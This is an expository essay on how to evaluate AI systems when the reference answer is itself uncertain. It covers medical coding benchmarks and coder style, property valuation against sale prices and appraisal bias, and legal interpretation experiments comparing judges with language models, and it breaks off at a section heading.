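Medical coders have 121 pages of official guidelines, compared with an essay grader's short rubric. Even so, two competent coders often produce different lists of codes for the same note. An AI scored against one coder's list therefore loses marks for its mistakes and for not sharing that coder's habits.

### What the rules settle and what they leave open

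ACI-Bench, a public collection of notes from medical visits, includes one about a 62-year-old man with shortness of breath and swollen legs. The doctor diagnosed a flare-up of heart failure and prescribed a diuretic. The man also used an insulin pump for type 1 diabetes, and the doctor ordered a blood test for that condition. The doctor referred him to a psychiatrist for depression. His acid reflux was stable on his current medication.

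A coder looks up each diagnosis in the classification's Alphabetic Index, then checks the code in the Tabular List, which gives the full code and any special instructions. Guidelines from CMS and NCHS settle many choices. For example, shortness of breath is a routine symptom of heart failure, so the coder doesn't code it separately. Each code must be as specific as the record allows. In a hospital, the coder can't code an abnormal test result as a diagnosis unless the doctor has said that it matters, but can ask the doctor about it.

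Other choices require judgment. For an outpatient visit like this one, the coder must include coexisting conditions that "require or affect patient care". One coder might include the reflux because the doctor continued the medication, while another might leave it out because nothing changed. Coders can also differ over whether a vague phrase supports a specific code, or whether the note links two conditions clearly enough. Some rules explicitly leave the choice open. If two diagnoses equally explain a hospital admission, the coder can usually list either one first.

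### Scoring a list of codes

*Precision* is the share of the AI's codes that are in the reference list. *Recall* is the share of the reference list that the AI found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × codes on both lists / (codes on the AI's list + codes on the reference list)

Suppose the reference list for this man contains heart failure, diabetes, depression and reflux. An AI leaves out reflux and adds codes for the insulin pump and the shortness of breath. Three of its five codes match, so its precision is 0.60. Those three cover three of the four reference codes, so its recall is 0.75. Its F1 is 6/9, or 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. The Jaccard similarity of the two lists is 50 on that scale, because F1 counts the shared codes twice.

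The shortness of breath code breaks a rule, while the other two differences could be matters of policy. F1 doesn't distinguish between them and gives no credit for near misses. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) gives the example of a model that "hallucinates" M54.50 when the reference code is M54.5, low back pain. But ICD-10-CM split M54.5 into longer codes, including M54.50, in October 2021, so a hospital could bill with the model's code today but not the reference code.

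### From recalling codes to choosing them

Early tests of language models measured a narrower skill than coding. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave models the description of a code and asked for the code itself. This mainly tested memory, whereas human coders look codes up. GPT-4 did best, but it gave the exact ICD-10-CM code only 33.9% of the time, according to a summary in *AI integration in nephrology*. Many wrong answers were close in meaning to the right one, and some of the codes did not exist.

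Models do much better when they can look codes up too. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 28 of 33 models had an F1 above 80 when they chose from a search engine's suggestions, although the test used short phrases and a simpler classification for primary care. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models tools to search the official references while coding hospital discharge summaries. The tools raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.6 (since superseded) from 18 to 35 for rare codes and from 50 to 58 for common codes.

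The models had more trouble choosing codes than finding them. They submitted less than 4% of the candidates their searches turned up, and only 36% to 56% of the submitted codes matched the hospital's. Yock and colleagues attribute most of the wrong codes to poor clinical judgment, because the models had usually checked the official entry before submitting them. But a different coder might have accepted some of those codes.

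The models also missed many codes for how and where an injury happened. Yock and colleagues treat these codes as mandatory, but in the United States reporting them is voluntary unless a state or an insurer requires it. A hospital that leaves them out may just have a different policy.

### Two teams and the same 110 notes

Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, tried to measure how much of the disagreement comes from such policies. The researchers, all at Amazon, compared the codes that two teams independently assigned to the same 110 ACI-Bench encounters. The teams' average Jaccard similarity was 73%. That is fairly high for this kind of work; the experts who coded Russian medical records for *RuCCoD* (2025) agreed on only 50% of codes.

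Two clinical coders then judged whether each code was defensible. They accepted 202 of one team's 225 codes and 197 of the other's 228. Removing the rejected codes raised the similarity only to 77%. Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to different policies on what to code and how much documentation to require. They call these differences *coding style*.

In one encounter, the two teams had no codes in common:

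| | Main complaint | Additional code |
|---|---|---|
| First coder | K59.09, other constipation | Z28.310, not vaccinated against COVID-19 |
| Second coder | K59.00, constipation, unspecified | G82.50, quadriplegia, unspecified |

An auditor judged all four codes defensible. If either list were the answer key, the other coder would have an F1 of zero.

Shing and colleagues express the idea as p(code | note, style), the probability that a coder assigns a code given both the note and the coder's style. The guidelines determine which codes are possible, and style makes some more likely than others. For example, a coder who records every documented condition might include the stable reflux 95% of the time, and one who records only conditions whose treatment changed might include it 5%. An evaluator who pooled their work would see reflux coded half the time and could mistake two consistent policies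 for random error.

To describe a style, they wrote a rubric with ten dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5. Six concern diagnoses: how many problems to code, how much to infer, whether to add administrative codes, how specific to be, how actively the doctor must be managing a condition to code it, and whether to include the patient's other illnesses. The other four concern procedures. For the number of problems to code, 1 means coding only the main complaint, 3 means also coding the problems the doctor dealt with that day, and 5 means coding every problem in the record.

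For each of five datasets, a language model scored 150 encounters and their human codes on this rubric. The researchers averaged the scores into a profile, turned it into written instructions and added them to the prompt of the coding model, Claude Opus 4.8. They compared this *matched* style with two extreme styles, one with every dimension set to 1 and one with every dimension set to 5. They also tried an *oracle* style, which gave each encounter its own profile based on the human codes the model was supposed to predict.

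| F1 for diagnosis codes | Visit summaries | Clinic notes | ACI-Bench, team Y | ACI-Bench, team M | Hospital stays (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no style | 44.5 | 28.8 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| Improved prompt, no style | 57.0 | 38.5 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 45.5 |
| Simple prompt, matched style | 59.1 | 55.2 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Every dimension at 1 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 10.7 |
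| Every dimension at 5 | 31.0 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 38.4 |
| Oracle style | 62.8 | 58.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 47.9 |

The matched style raised F1 on all four outpatient datasets, by as much as 26 points on the clinic notes. It also narrowed the differences between four ways of prompting a model to code, whose overall averages ranged from 39 to 49 without it and from 52 to 56 with it. It did not help with hospital stays, and it made little difference to procedure codes. Shing and colleagues conclude that much of what evaluators count as model error is a difference in style.

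### How much of the apparent error is style?

The profiles of the two ACI-Bench teams cast doubt on that conclusion. They were almost identical, even though the teams disagreed on about a quarter of their codes. Shing and colleagues reasonably infer that their rubric misses some aspects of style. But because the model received nearly the same instructions for both teams, its gain of about 20 points against each must come mostly from habits the teams share, such as listing only about two codes per visit, rather than from their differences.

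With the simple prompt, the model also agreed with each team much less than the teams agreed with each other. Its F1 was below 50 against either team. F1 is never lower than Jaccard similarity, so the teams' F1 with each other must be at least 73, and the formulas put it at about 84 at most. Many evaluators would call it an error if the model didn't follow a convention that two independent teams share, though better instructions can fix it. The improved prompt, which didn't describe any dataset's style, produced more than half of the gain. Adding the matched style to that prompt raised F1 by only another 4 or 5 points on these notes.

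The model's extra codes might still have been defensible, but we can't tell because the auditors reviewed only the human teams' codes.

The auditors also judged only the codes that were present, not missing ones. In the constipation example, the rules required a code for the patient's quadriplegia if it affected the visit and excluded one if it didn't, so either the first coder missed a code or the second added one that didn't belong. An unclear note could make either choice defensible, but auditing individual codes can't establish that both lists were complete. Some of the remaining gap after the audit may therefore be omissions. The auditors also had to give a reason only when they rejected a code, which made accepting one easier.

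The largest gain may reflect imitation more than competence. The clinic notes had very short code lists that almost never included the patient's other illnesses. Setting every dimension to 1 produced 22 of the 26 points. If the original coders left out conditions that affected care, matching their style led the model to leave them out too, which raised its F1 score. Nobody audited these codes, and some may have come from AI-assisted coding.

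The extreme styles are weak evidence of how much working coders differ, because parts of the rubric go beyond what the guidelines allow. With inference set to 5, the model is told to infer diagnoses from test results and medications, and with specificity set to 1, it is told always to use unspecified codes. The large drops in F1 show that the model follows such instructions. Shing and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences approach the limits of compliance.

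A better test of competence would sort codes into those the guidelines require, those they forbid and those they leave optional. A competent model should vary its optional codes with the style instructions, keep its required codes the same and never use the forbidden ones.

The researchers also had a lot of control over the evidence. They designed the rubric after looking at the data and talking to coders. The visit summaries and clinic notes are internal, so outsiders can't check the largest gain. One team's codes came from *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper that Shing co-wrote with Yuan and others. Amazon sells medical coding software and benefits if people believe that benchmarks underrate AI coders. None of this makes the results wrong, but an independent team should repeat the study with a different rubric and an audit of the model's codes.

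There is fairly strong evidence that human coders disagree for reasons other than obvious mistakes, but much weaker evidence that most of the model's errors are differences in style.

### Codes from records the model never sees

Shing and colleagues suspect that the matched style failed on MIMIC-IV because they designed the rubric for outpatient visits. MIMIC-IV contains records from a Boston hospital and averages 14.5 codes per stay, compared with 2.3 per outpatient visit. The MIMIC-IV profile was already near the top of the scale on several dimensions.

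Missing records are another likely reason. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) explains that the hospital's coders worked from the full chart, while the public release includes discharge summaries but omits other documents they used. Many codes therefore have no supporting evidence in the text the model reads, and style instructions can't supply it.

Suppose a coder assigned 14 codes to a hospital stay and 4 of them depended on unreleased documents. An AI that coded the summary perfectly would find the other 10, for an F1 of 20/24, or 83%. It could score higher only by guessing codes the summary doesn't support, for example from which diagnoses usually appear together. An auditor would reject those guesses on a real bill.

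Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem in an older version of the database when they created *MDACE* (2023). They had professional coders recode 302 hospital stays, and the new codes overlapped poorly with the originals. More than 37% of the stays had no surgical notes, and this gap accounted for a third of the missing codes. Coding rules had also changed since the original coding.

PLM-ICD, an older kind of model trained on MIMIC-IV, shows how well a system can learn one hospital's coding habits. In tests by Shing and colleagues, it had an F1 of 50.1 on MIMIC-IV, slightly better than any of the language model methods, but 11.4 on the clinic notes.

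### Asking coders to review the results

Expert reviewers can give credit that F1 does not. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), reviewers found that a model often understood the clinical situation but chose an inexact code, and that it listed too many codes. Such a model could help a human coder by suggesting codes, even if its F1 were mediocre.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports a 13-week randomised trial of this arrangement with ten certified coders. AI assistance significantly reduced coding time, and accuracy stayed about the same. The sample was small, and the result applies to coders who could correct the AI's mistakes, not to the AI working alone.

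### When payment shapes the convention

A common coding habit can still defeat the purpose of coding, especially when extra codes bring in money. Hospitals in many countries receive a fixed payment for each stay based on its *diagnosis-related group*, and an additional diagnosis can move a stay into a higher-paying group.

Extra diagnoses also pay in Medicare Advantage, where *coding intensity* is the tendency to record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same people. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that coding intensity raised members' risk scores, which determine payment, by about 14% in 2024, and projects 10% for 2026. The government will reduce the scores by 5.9% to compensate, which leaves them about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035) and costs $22 billion. The memo *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), from a group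 that supports Medicare Advantage, cites a government analysis that puts coding intensity at only 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC says the available data often aren't enough to distinguish fuller documentation from fraud.

A dispute over anaemia in new mothers shows why the two are hard to separate. Blue Cross Blue Shield, an association of insurers, found that at some hospitals the share of maternity patients coded as having anaemia from blood loss rose from 4% in 2022 to 12.3% in 2025. At other hospitals it stayed at about 8%, and the share who had transfusions stayed at about 1% in both groups, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that an audit of the hospital system with the steepest rise found that fewer than 20% of cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

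The insurers have a financial interest in this finding, and the transfusion rate is a poor test. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective* points out that a condition can be coded because it required evaluation or monitoring, even without a transfusion. The hospitals with the surge also started at half the rate of the others, so part of the rise may have been overdue.

The audit result is harder to explain away, but it may not show a coding error. Coders go by the doctor's diagnosis, not the evidence behind it, so they could have followed the rules in every case while most of the patients did not meet the clinical definition. In that case, an evaluator who compared the codes with the notes would find nothing wrong, and an AI that had learned to reproduce the codes would get a high F1.

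AI may also be changing the notes themselves. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, discuss AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. In one study of cancer clinics, scribes raised the average number of documented diagnoses per visit from 3.0 to 4.1. Dai and colleagues note that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions, so the extra diagnoses may be accurate.

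A study by the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield attributes $942 million in added costs through 2025 to AI-assisted coding, according to *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026). The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such accusations unsubstantiated. The association has an interest in the payments, and also in the rules, because it is one of the four organisations that approve the official coding guidelines.

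## How can an AI valuation be tested when true value is never observed?

Unlike a diagnosis code, a house valuation can sometimes be compared with a later sale price. But that price isn't quite the quantity the AI had to estimate, and an appraiser who already knows the price can match it without any skill.

### What a sale price measures

*Market value* is the amount a property would most probably fetch if it went on the open market on a given date. An actual sale happens only once, and the price depends on who was looking that month and how badly the seller needed to move. Kummerow, in *Theory for Real Estate Valuation*, therefore treats it as one draw from the prices that were possible:

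observed price = mean of the possible prices + random error

Suppose the possible prices for a house have a standard deviation of 6% around its market value. A valuer who knew the market value exactly would come within 10% of the sale price about 90% of the time, which is the highest score any valuer could expect on this test. If the valuer's own errors have a standard deviation of 8%, the gaps between valuation and price have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²), or 10%, and the share within 10% falls to 68%.

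This randomness doesn't stop an evaluator from comparing two valuers, because it adds the same amount to both their scores:

average squared gap from price = average squared error of the valuation + variance of the random part of the price

A second valuer with errors of 10% would have typical gaps of 11.7%, compared with 10% for the first, so over enough sales the better valuer will still have the smaller typical gap. But the formula assumes that a valuer's errors are unrelated to the random part of the price, which is no longer true once the valuer has seen the price.

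### Accuracy and variation

*Valuation accuracy* is how close valuations come to sale prices. *Valuation variation* is how much valuers differ on the value of the same property at the same date. Researchers can measure variation even for a property that never sells, but they must measure accuracy to detect a bias that the valuers share.

The index company MSCI compares commercial properties' sale prices with the last valuation that the sale had not influenced, adjusted for market movements. The average absolute gap was 7.6% in 2025 and 9.1% in 2024, according to MSCI's *Valuation and Sale Price Comparison 2025*. It has mostly stayed near 9% or 10% since 2000, according to MSCI's *Lighter Transaction Evidence May Not Be the Constraint for Valuations*. An older study by Matysiak and Wang, summarised by Man, covered 317 investment properties between 1973 and 1991. The price was within 10% of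 the valuation for only 30% of them, and within 20% for 70%. Adair, Berry and McGreal studied homes in Belfast in *Valuation of residential property* (1996). They rejected the idea that valuers come within 5% of the price and thought a 10% margin more credible.

*An analysis of valuation variation in the UK commercial property market* (Adair, Hutchison and colleagues, 1996) measured how far valuations of the same property strayed from their mean. Over 80% of valuations were within 20% of the mean for properties let at the current market rent, and over 90% for properties whose rent was due to change. These results fall short of the profession's traditional claim to value within 5% or 10%.

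### The margin of error in English courts

English courts have had to set how far a valuation can be from the correct figure before the valuer may be liable for negligence. The Court of Appeal's *Rowland Phillip Bratt v Nigel Lawson Jones* (2025) traces the rule to *Singer & Friedlander v John D Wood* (1977). In that case, Mr Justice Watkins accepted evidence that a competent valuation should fall within 10% either side of the right figure, or about 15% in exceptional circumstances, a range he called the "bracket". The evidence came from the defendants' expert witness and the surveyor whose valuation was in dispute, although the other side's advisers did not object to it.

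The right valuation is the one a careful and experienced valuer would have reached at the time, whatever the property later sold for. CBRE, a property firm, valued a development site at £17.5 million in April 2007, and the site sold for £3.75 million in 2012, after the financial crash (isurv's *Dunfermline Building Society (in building society special administration) v CBRE LTD*). The court put the 2007 value at £16.2 million and allowed a margin of error of 15%. The property law consultant Allyson Colby explains that CBRE's figure was only 8% too high, so the lender lost its case even though CBRE's approach had flaws.

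In *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis* (2010), Mr Justice Coulson summarised the usual margins as 5% for a standard home, 10% for a one-off property and 15% or more for a property with exceptional features. Judges have resisted higher margins. One rejected 20% for a care home in a listed building, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

A valuation outside the bracket is not automatically negligent. Under *Merivale Moore v Strutt & Parker*, an earlier Court of Appeal decision, the claimant must also prove that the valuer departed from practices that a respectable body of professional opinion accepts.

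Rowland Bratt's case involved the opposite situation, a flawed valuation inside the bracket. A developer had an option to buy Bratt's land in Oxfordshire for 90% of its market value. Bratt's surveyor valued the land at £8 million and the developer's at £1.766 million. The two sides appointed Nigel Jones as an independent valuer, and he valued it at £4.075 million, based mainly on the sale of one similar site. The trial judge thought Jones had treated the cost of better-than-standard building features inconsistently between the two sites. After correcting this and an interest rate, the judge arrived at £4,746,860. Jones's valuation was 14.15% below that. Bratt lost because the judge allowed a margin of between 10% and 15%. The judge would otherwise have been inclined to find Jones negligent and award £495,000.

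The Court of Appeal upheld the result because *Merivale Moore* bound it, but doubted that a valuation inside the bracket should protect a careless valuer. Gregson (2026), in *Negligent Valuations and the Margin for Error*, argues that it should not, because a client would rightly object to a valuer who picked a number at random, even if the number happened to be close. Gregson concedes that the rule helps lawyers predict who will win, but points out that the two sides can still dispute the correct value and the width of the bracket.

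Both the "correct" value and the margin of error allowed around it come largely from other valuers. In Bratt's case, the "correct" value was Jones's own valuation with two corrections, and the only expert evidence on the margin came from Jones's side. *Property valuation variation and the 'margin of error' in the UK* (Crosby, Lavers and Murdoch, 1998) concluded that the margin has no empirical basis. A follow-up, *Expert Valuation Witnesses in Australia and the UK* (Crosby, Kincaid and colleagues, 2001), found that opposing experts' valuations in 40 British negligence cases differed by 22% on average, and by 17% for homes. Yet expert witnesses routinely told courts that competent valuers rarely differ by more than 15%.

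These cases probably exaggerate ordinary variation, because people litigate over difficult properties and pay the experts who testify for them. In a survey by Crosby and colleagues, about 65% of arbitrators and independent experts thought expert witnesses usually or always fitted their evidence to the client's case. Judges don't always defer to experts. According to The Academy of Experts' *Webb Resolutions v E.Surv + Blemain Finance v E.Surv*, Coulson set a margin of 10% in a case about a loan from Blemain Finance, despite the two experts' agreed evidence on the point.

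An evaluator who counts an AI's valuation as correct if it is within 10% of an expert's figure is using the same kind of bracket. If every appraiser in a district values homes 12% too high, an AI that gets the market value exactly right will be 10.7% below their valuations and fail.

### When the appraiser knows the contract price

In an American home purchase, the lender orders an appraisal after the buyer and seller agree on a price, and the appraiser sees the contract. The sale can go ahead if the appraisal is at or above the contract price. If it is lower, the buyer may have to find more cash or renegotiate, and the sale can collapse.

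*Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) examined 17 million purchase loans that the mortgage company Fannie Mae guaranteed between 1992 and 2015. The appraisal was above the sale price for 64.5% of the loans, exactly equal for 32.3%, and below for less than 4%. This pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove bias, partly because some buyers with low appraisals would have negotiated a lower price or dropped out.

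Their better evidence comes from 8,533 foreclosed homes that Fannie Mae owned. One appraiser valued each home before it went on sale. A second appraiser, who knew the contract price, valued it for the buyer's lender within six months. Nobody altered the home in between.

| Appraised value | Appraiser did not know the contract price | Appraiser knew the contract price |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the contract price | 60.6% | 84.3% |
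| Exactly equal to it | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Below it | 55.3% | 7.3% |

The second appraisals were 5.7% higher on average, or 4.2% after an adjustment for changes in local house prices.

The informed appraisers reached higher values at each step of an ordinary appraisal. They chose comparable sales whose average prices were more often above the contract price, and then adjusted those prices more favourably. When weighting the comparables, they nearly always gave more weight to the expensive ones if a plain average would have fallen below the contract price, but rarely did so if the average was already high enough. A later paper, *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2019), identified this weighting as the main source of bias. It brought an additional 23% of appraisals up to at least the contract price. The bias was also more likely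 when appraisers often worked with the loan officer or estate agent involved.

Some appraisers apparently go further and misreport the facts. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* compares reports in which the same appraiser described the same comparable house more than once. Some appraisers seemed to understate the comparable's features when the contract price of the home being bought was above a computer's estimate of its value. This makes the comparable look inferior, which justifies a higher value for the home being bought.

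The contract price is useful evidence about the market because a real buyer agreed to pay it. But an appraiser using it as evidence would move towards it from both directions, and the informed appraisers mostly moved up. The study is limited because foreclosed homes are unusual, and because the first appraisal helped Fannie Mae to market the home and so may have influenced the price that buyers agreed to. If it did, the 60.6% makes the uninformed appraisers look better than they should.

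The two appraisers also disagreed about the house itself. On six-point scales, they gave the same rating for quality of construction in 60.1% of cases and for condition in 55.9%. An AI that takes these ratings as facts is using inputs that can depend on which appraiser rated the house.

### How copying the price wins

In this invented example, an evaluator scores an appraiser against an independent AI. The appraiser copies every contract price, and each sale goes through at that price. The market values are known only because the example is invented.

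| | Market value | Contract and sale price | Appraiser | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | $400,000 | $430,000 | $430,000 | $408,000 |
| House 2 | $300,000 | $285,000 | $285,000 | $291,000 |
| House 3 | $500,000 | $540,000 | $540,000 | $490,000 |
| House 4 | $250,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 | $255,000 |
| Average gap from sale price | | | 0% | 5.7% |
| Average gap from market value | | | 6.1% | 2.3% |

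The appraiser gets a perfect score for accuracy against price, but the AI is much closer to the market value.

The lender would be better off with the AI, because an appraisal that always equals the price can never show that a buyer has overpaid. Suppose the lender lends 80% of the appraised value or the price, whichever is lower. On the first house, the copied appraisal allows a loan of $344,000, which is 86% of what the house is worth. The AI's valuation would limit the loan to $326,400.

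If the evaluator instead trained an AI on past appraisals, the AI might learn to copy the contract price too, which would make it more accurate but useless for this purpose.

### Testing automated valuation models

An *automated valuation model* (AVM) is a program that estimates a property's value, usually from past sales and property records. In a fair test, the tester records the model's estimate for every home in an area before the homes are listed for sale, waits for some of them to sell, and compares the sale prices with the recorded estimates. Recording the estimates at the contract date would be too late, because the model could already have used the asking price, which reveals much of what the sale price will be.

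The usual measure is the share of estimates within 10% of the sale price. A tester should also report the average gap with its sign, since a model could be within 10% on most homes and still be too high on nearly all of them. If the market rises by 4% between the estimates and the sales, even perfect estimates will look about 4% too low, so the tester has to adjust for the rise or keep the interval short.

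A model can also improve its score by declining to value difficult homes. Suppose one AVM values 95% of 10,000 homes and is within 10% of the price on 80% of those, while another values only 60% and is within 10% on 88%. The second has the higher accuracy rate, but it gives close estimates for 5,280 homes, compared with 7,600 for the first. Even a careful test covers only homes that sold, which may differ from homes whose owners refinance instead.

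In the United States, a federal rule on AVMs took effect on October 1, 2025, as Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains. It covers mortgage lenders, and companies that package mortgages into securities, when they use an AVM to value a borrower's main home. The rule's text, in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), requires them to have controls that:

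- give good grounds for trusting the estimates
- guard the data against tampering
- try to keep out conflicts of interest
- test and review the estimates on random samples
- obey the laws against discrimination

The rule applies to decisions such as granting or changing a loan, but not to monitoring existing loans. It leaves each institution to design its own controls and sets no minimum accuracy. Several commenters wanted an independent body to test AVMs. The agencies replied that such a body could be useful and that lenders were free to work with one, but they did not create one.

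This flexibility lets the controls change with the technology and spares small lenders from running the same programme as large banks. It also lets lenders choose the reference standard. If a lender checked its AVM against ordinary purchase appraisals, it would be comparing the model's estimates with those of appraisers who knew the contract price, and an unbiased model would tend to look too low.

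The rule does not apply to an AVM that a licensed or certified appraiser uses in developing an appraisal. The appraiser remains responsible for that value under professional standards. In Britain, a Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors standard that came into force in March 2026 similarly requires surveyors to judge for themselves whether an AI's output is reliable, and to tell clients when they use AI. Both arrangements rely on the professional to notice a bad estimate, which is harder after seeing the AI's figure.

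### How well language models estimate prices

Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, tested three language models on homes in King County (around Seattle), Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. Each prompt described a home and could include a market report and up to ten other homes with their prices. The best general method was to give ten examples, half nearby and half with similar features. They compared the models with LightGBM, a standard machine learning program trained on thousands of homes from each place, and with a simple average of ten comparable homes.

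| | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average error** | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.1% | 34.4% | 18.3% | 40.2% |
| Average of comparable homes | 21.1% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 38.1% |
| LightGBM | 13.8% | 26.3% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| **Prices inside the "90%" range** | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
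| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |
| LightGBM | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

The language models usually did better than the simple average but worse than LightGBM. They did worst in Beijing, where prices changed quickly and location affected them in complicated ways. Adding a market report to the prompt cut Llama's error there from 40.2% to 33.2%. In King County, GPT-4o-mini matched LightGBM, with an error of 13.9%, when its prompt contained a market report and ten nearby sales. That was the best of twelve kinds of prompt, so some of the improvement may be luck.

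The price ranges were a more serious problem. Geerts and colleagues asked each language model for a range that would contain the true price 90% of the time, and none came close. GPT-4o-mini's ranges in King County were about $98,000 wide on average, compared with $316,000 for LightGBM. Narrow ranges that are usually wrong could falsely reassure a lender, whereas a wide range would at least show that a home needs a closer look.

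The results are hard to interpret for several reasons. The King County and Beijing prices were already public, so the models might have seen them in training, although errors of 40% suggest that they had not memorised the Beijing prices. The Barcelona figures are asking prices rather than sale prices. No appraisers valued the same homes, so the errors can't show whether the models are better or worse than people. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 are far behind the models of 2026. A current test would need homes that sold after the model's training ended, with estimates from both the AI and appraisers who had not seen the sale contract.

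### When no price arrives

Many valuations concern things that nobody is selling. For its *Market Value Survey*, the British government obtained valuations of all the homes in a national housing sample, including those owned by councils and housing associations (MHCLG's *Market Value Survey 2024 technical report*). Investment funds regularly value office blocks and private companies they may hold for years. By the time a company is sold, it may have new products and new debts, so the price is weak evidence of whether an earlier valuation was right.

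Sales of similar assets can still reveal a shared bias. Zander reports a comparison by Jim Costello of MSCI Research, which found that by mid-2024 appraised values for offices in American city centres had fallen 43% from their peak, while an index based on sales had fallen 51%. If both started from the same level, the appraisals were about 16% above the sales index (57 / 49 = 1.16). Some of the gap may exist because the offices that sold were in worse condition or had more desperate owners.

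Without comparable sales, an evaluator can measure only how much valuations vary and whether they are consistent. For a private company, several analysts and the AI could independently value the business from the same accounts, with any value a fund has already reported left out. The evaluator could then change one fact, such as the loss of the largest customer, and check that each valuation falls by a plausible amount. An AI could pass both tests and still share the analysts' excessive optimism about the whole industry.

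## Should AI legal interpretation match doctrine, judges or ordinary readers?

An evaluator can check a house valuation against the eventual sale price, but legal interpretation has no comparable outcome. The evaluator must also choose what kind of answer to score the AI against. *Doctrine*, the body of binding rules and precedents, may require one answer while judges in practice give another. Many legal rules also require courts to read a word as ordinary people would, so ordinary readers' understanding is a third possible target.

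### One trampoline, three answer keys

James Snell, the landscaper whose insurer refused to defend him, lost his appeal because of his answer on the application form, even though the court assumed for the sake of argument that "landscaping" was ambiguous and read it in his favour. Judge Newsom joined Branch's opinion and wrote separately on whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, which the court had not needed to decide.

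Newsom had spent hours on that question, but the dictionaries gave no clear test. If landscaping had to be natural, it would exclude walkways, and if it had to improve appearance, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep a basement dry. Photographs of the finished trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word. Its definition covered changes made for "aesthetic or practical purposes", including paths and fences. They also asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered yes, and Bard answered that it depended on the definition.

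| Target | What the evaluator asks | Answer in Snell's case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | What do the policy, the statute and the binding cases require? | No cover, because Snell's application ruled out this work |
| Judges | How do judges decide the question in practice? | Not landscaping, according to the trial judge; the appeal court left the point open |
| Ordinary speakers | Would most people call this landscaping? | Unknown, because nobody surveyed them |

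Even the doctrinal answer depends on an authority that could be wrong. Newsom thought the Alabama statute covered only applications that the policy incorporates. The Alabama Supreme Court, which has the last word on state law, had read the statute to cover every application, so Newsom applied a reading he believed was wrong.

The right target depends on who is using the AI. A lawyer advising Snell on whether to sue needs a forecast of what judges will do. A judge needs to know what doctrine requires, and can't replace a decision with a forecast, just as Hart's scorer can't settle the score by guessing what the scorer will announce. Where doctrine gives words their ordinary meaning, as it does for Alabama insurance contracts, the judge also needs to know how people use them. Ordinary people's judgments also matter when a legal standard depends on what is reasonable, and Arbel (2025), in *The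 Silicon Reasonable Person*, considers whether AI can predict those judgments.

### A war crimes appeal

Judges' decisions would be a good substitute for doctrine if judges reliably followed it. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested this with 31 US federal judges. Each had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians. The legal issue was whether a person can be guilty of aiding such crimes without "specifically directing" the help towards them.

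Spamann and Klöhn gave half the judges a precedent that supported the conviction and the other half one that supported reversing it. They also varied the defendant. One expressed deep regret and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while the other publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character.

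Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. The model upheld the conviction significantly more often when the precedent supported it, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. Law students had behaved similarly in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant. It upheld that conviction every time, compared with 40% of the judges.

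In 12 of 14 repetitions with other models or settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy affected Llama 4 Scout's decisions but not Gemini 3 Pro's, which followed the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it received only summaries of the longest documents. That explanation doesn't fit their own description, in which those details appeared only in the briefs and the agreed facts, and GPT-4o received both in full.

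The experiment shows what influenced each group, but it can't show who was right. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could legitimately depart from them, and remorse might bear on the defendant's intent. The sample was also small, and the judges upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards reversal, which neither law nor sympathy explains. The 25 runs of GPT-4o show how stable one model is, so they can't be treated as votes from 25 independent people.

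### A car accident and two states' laws

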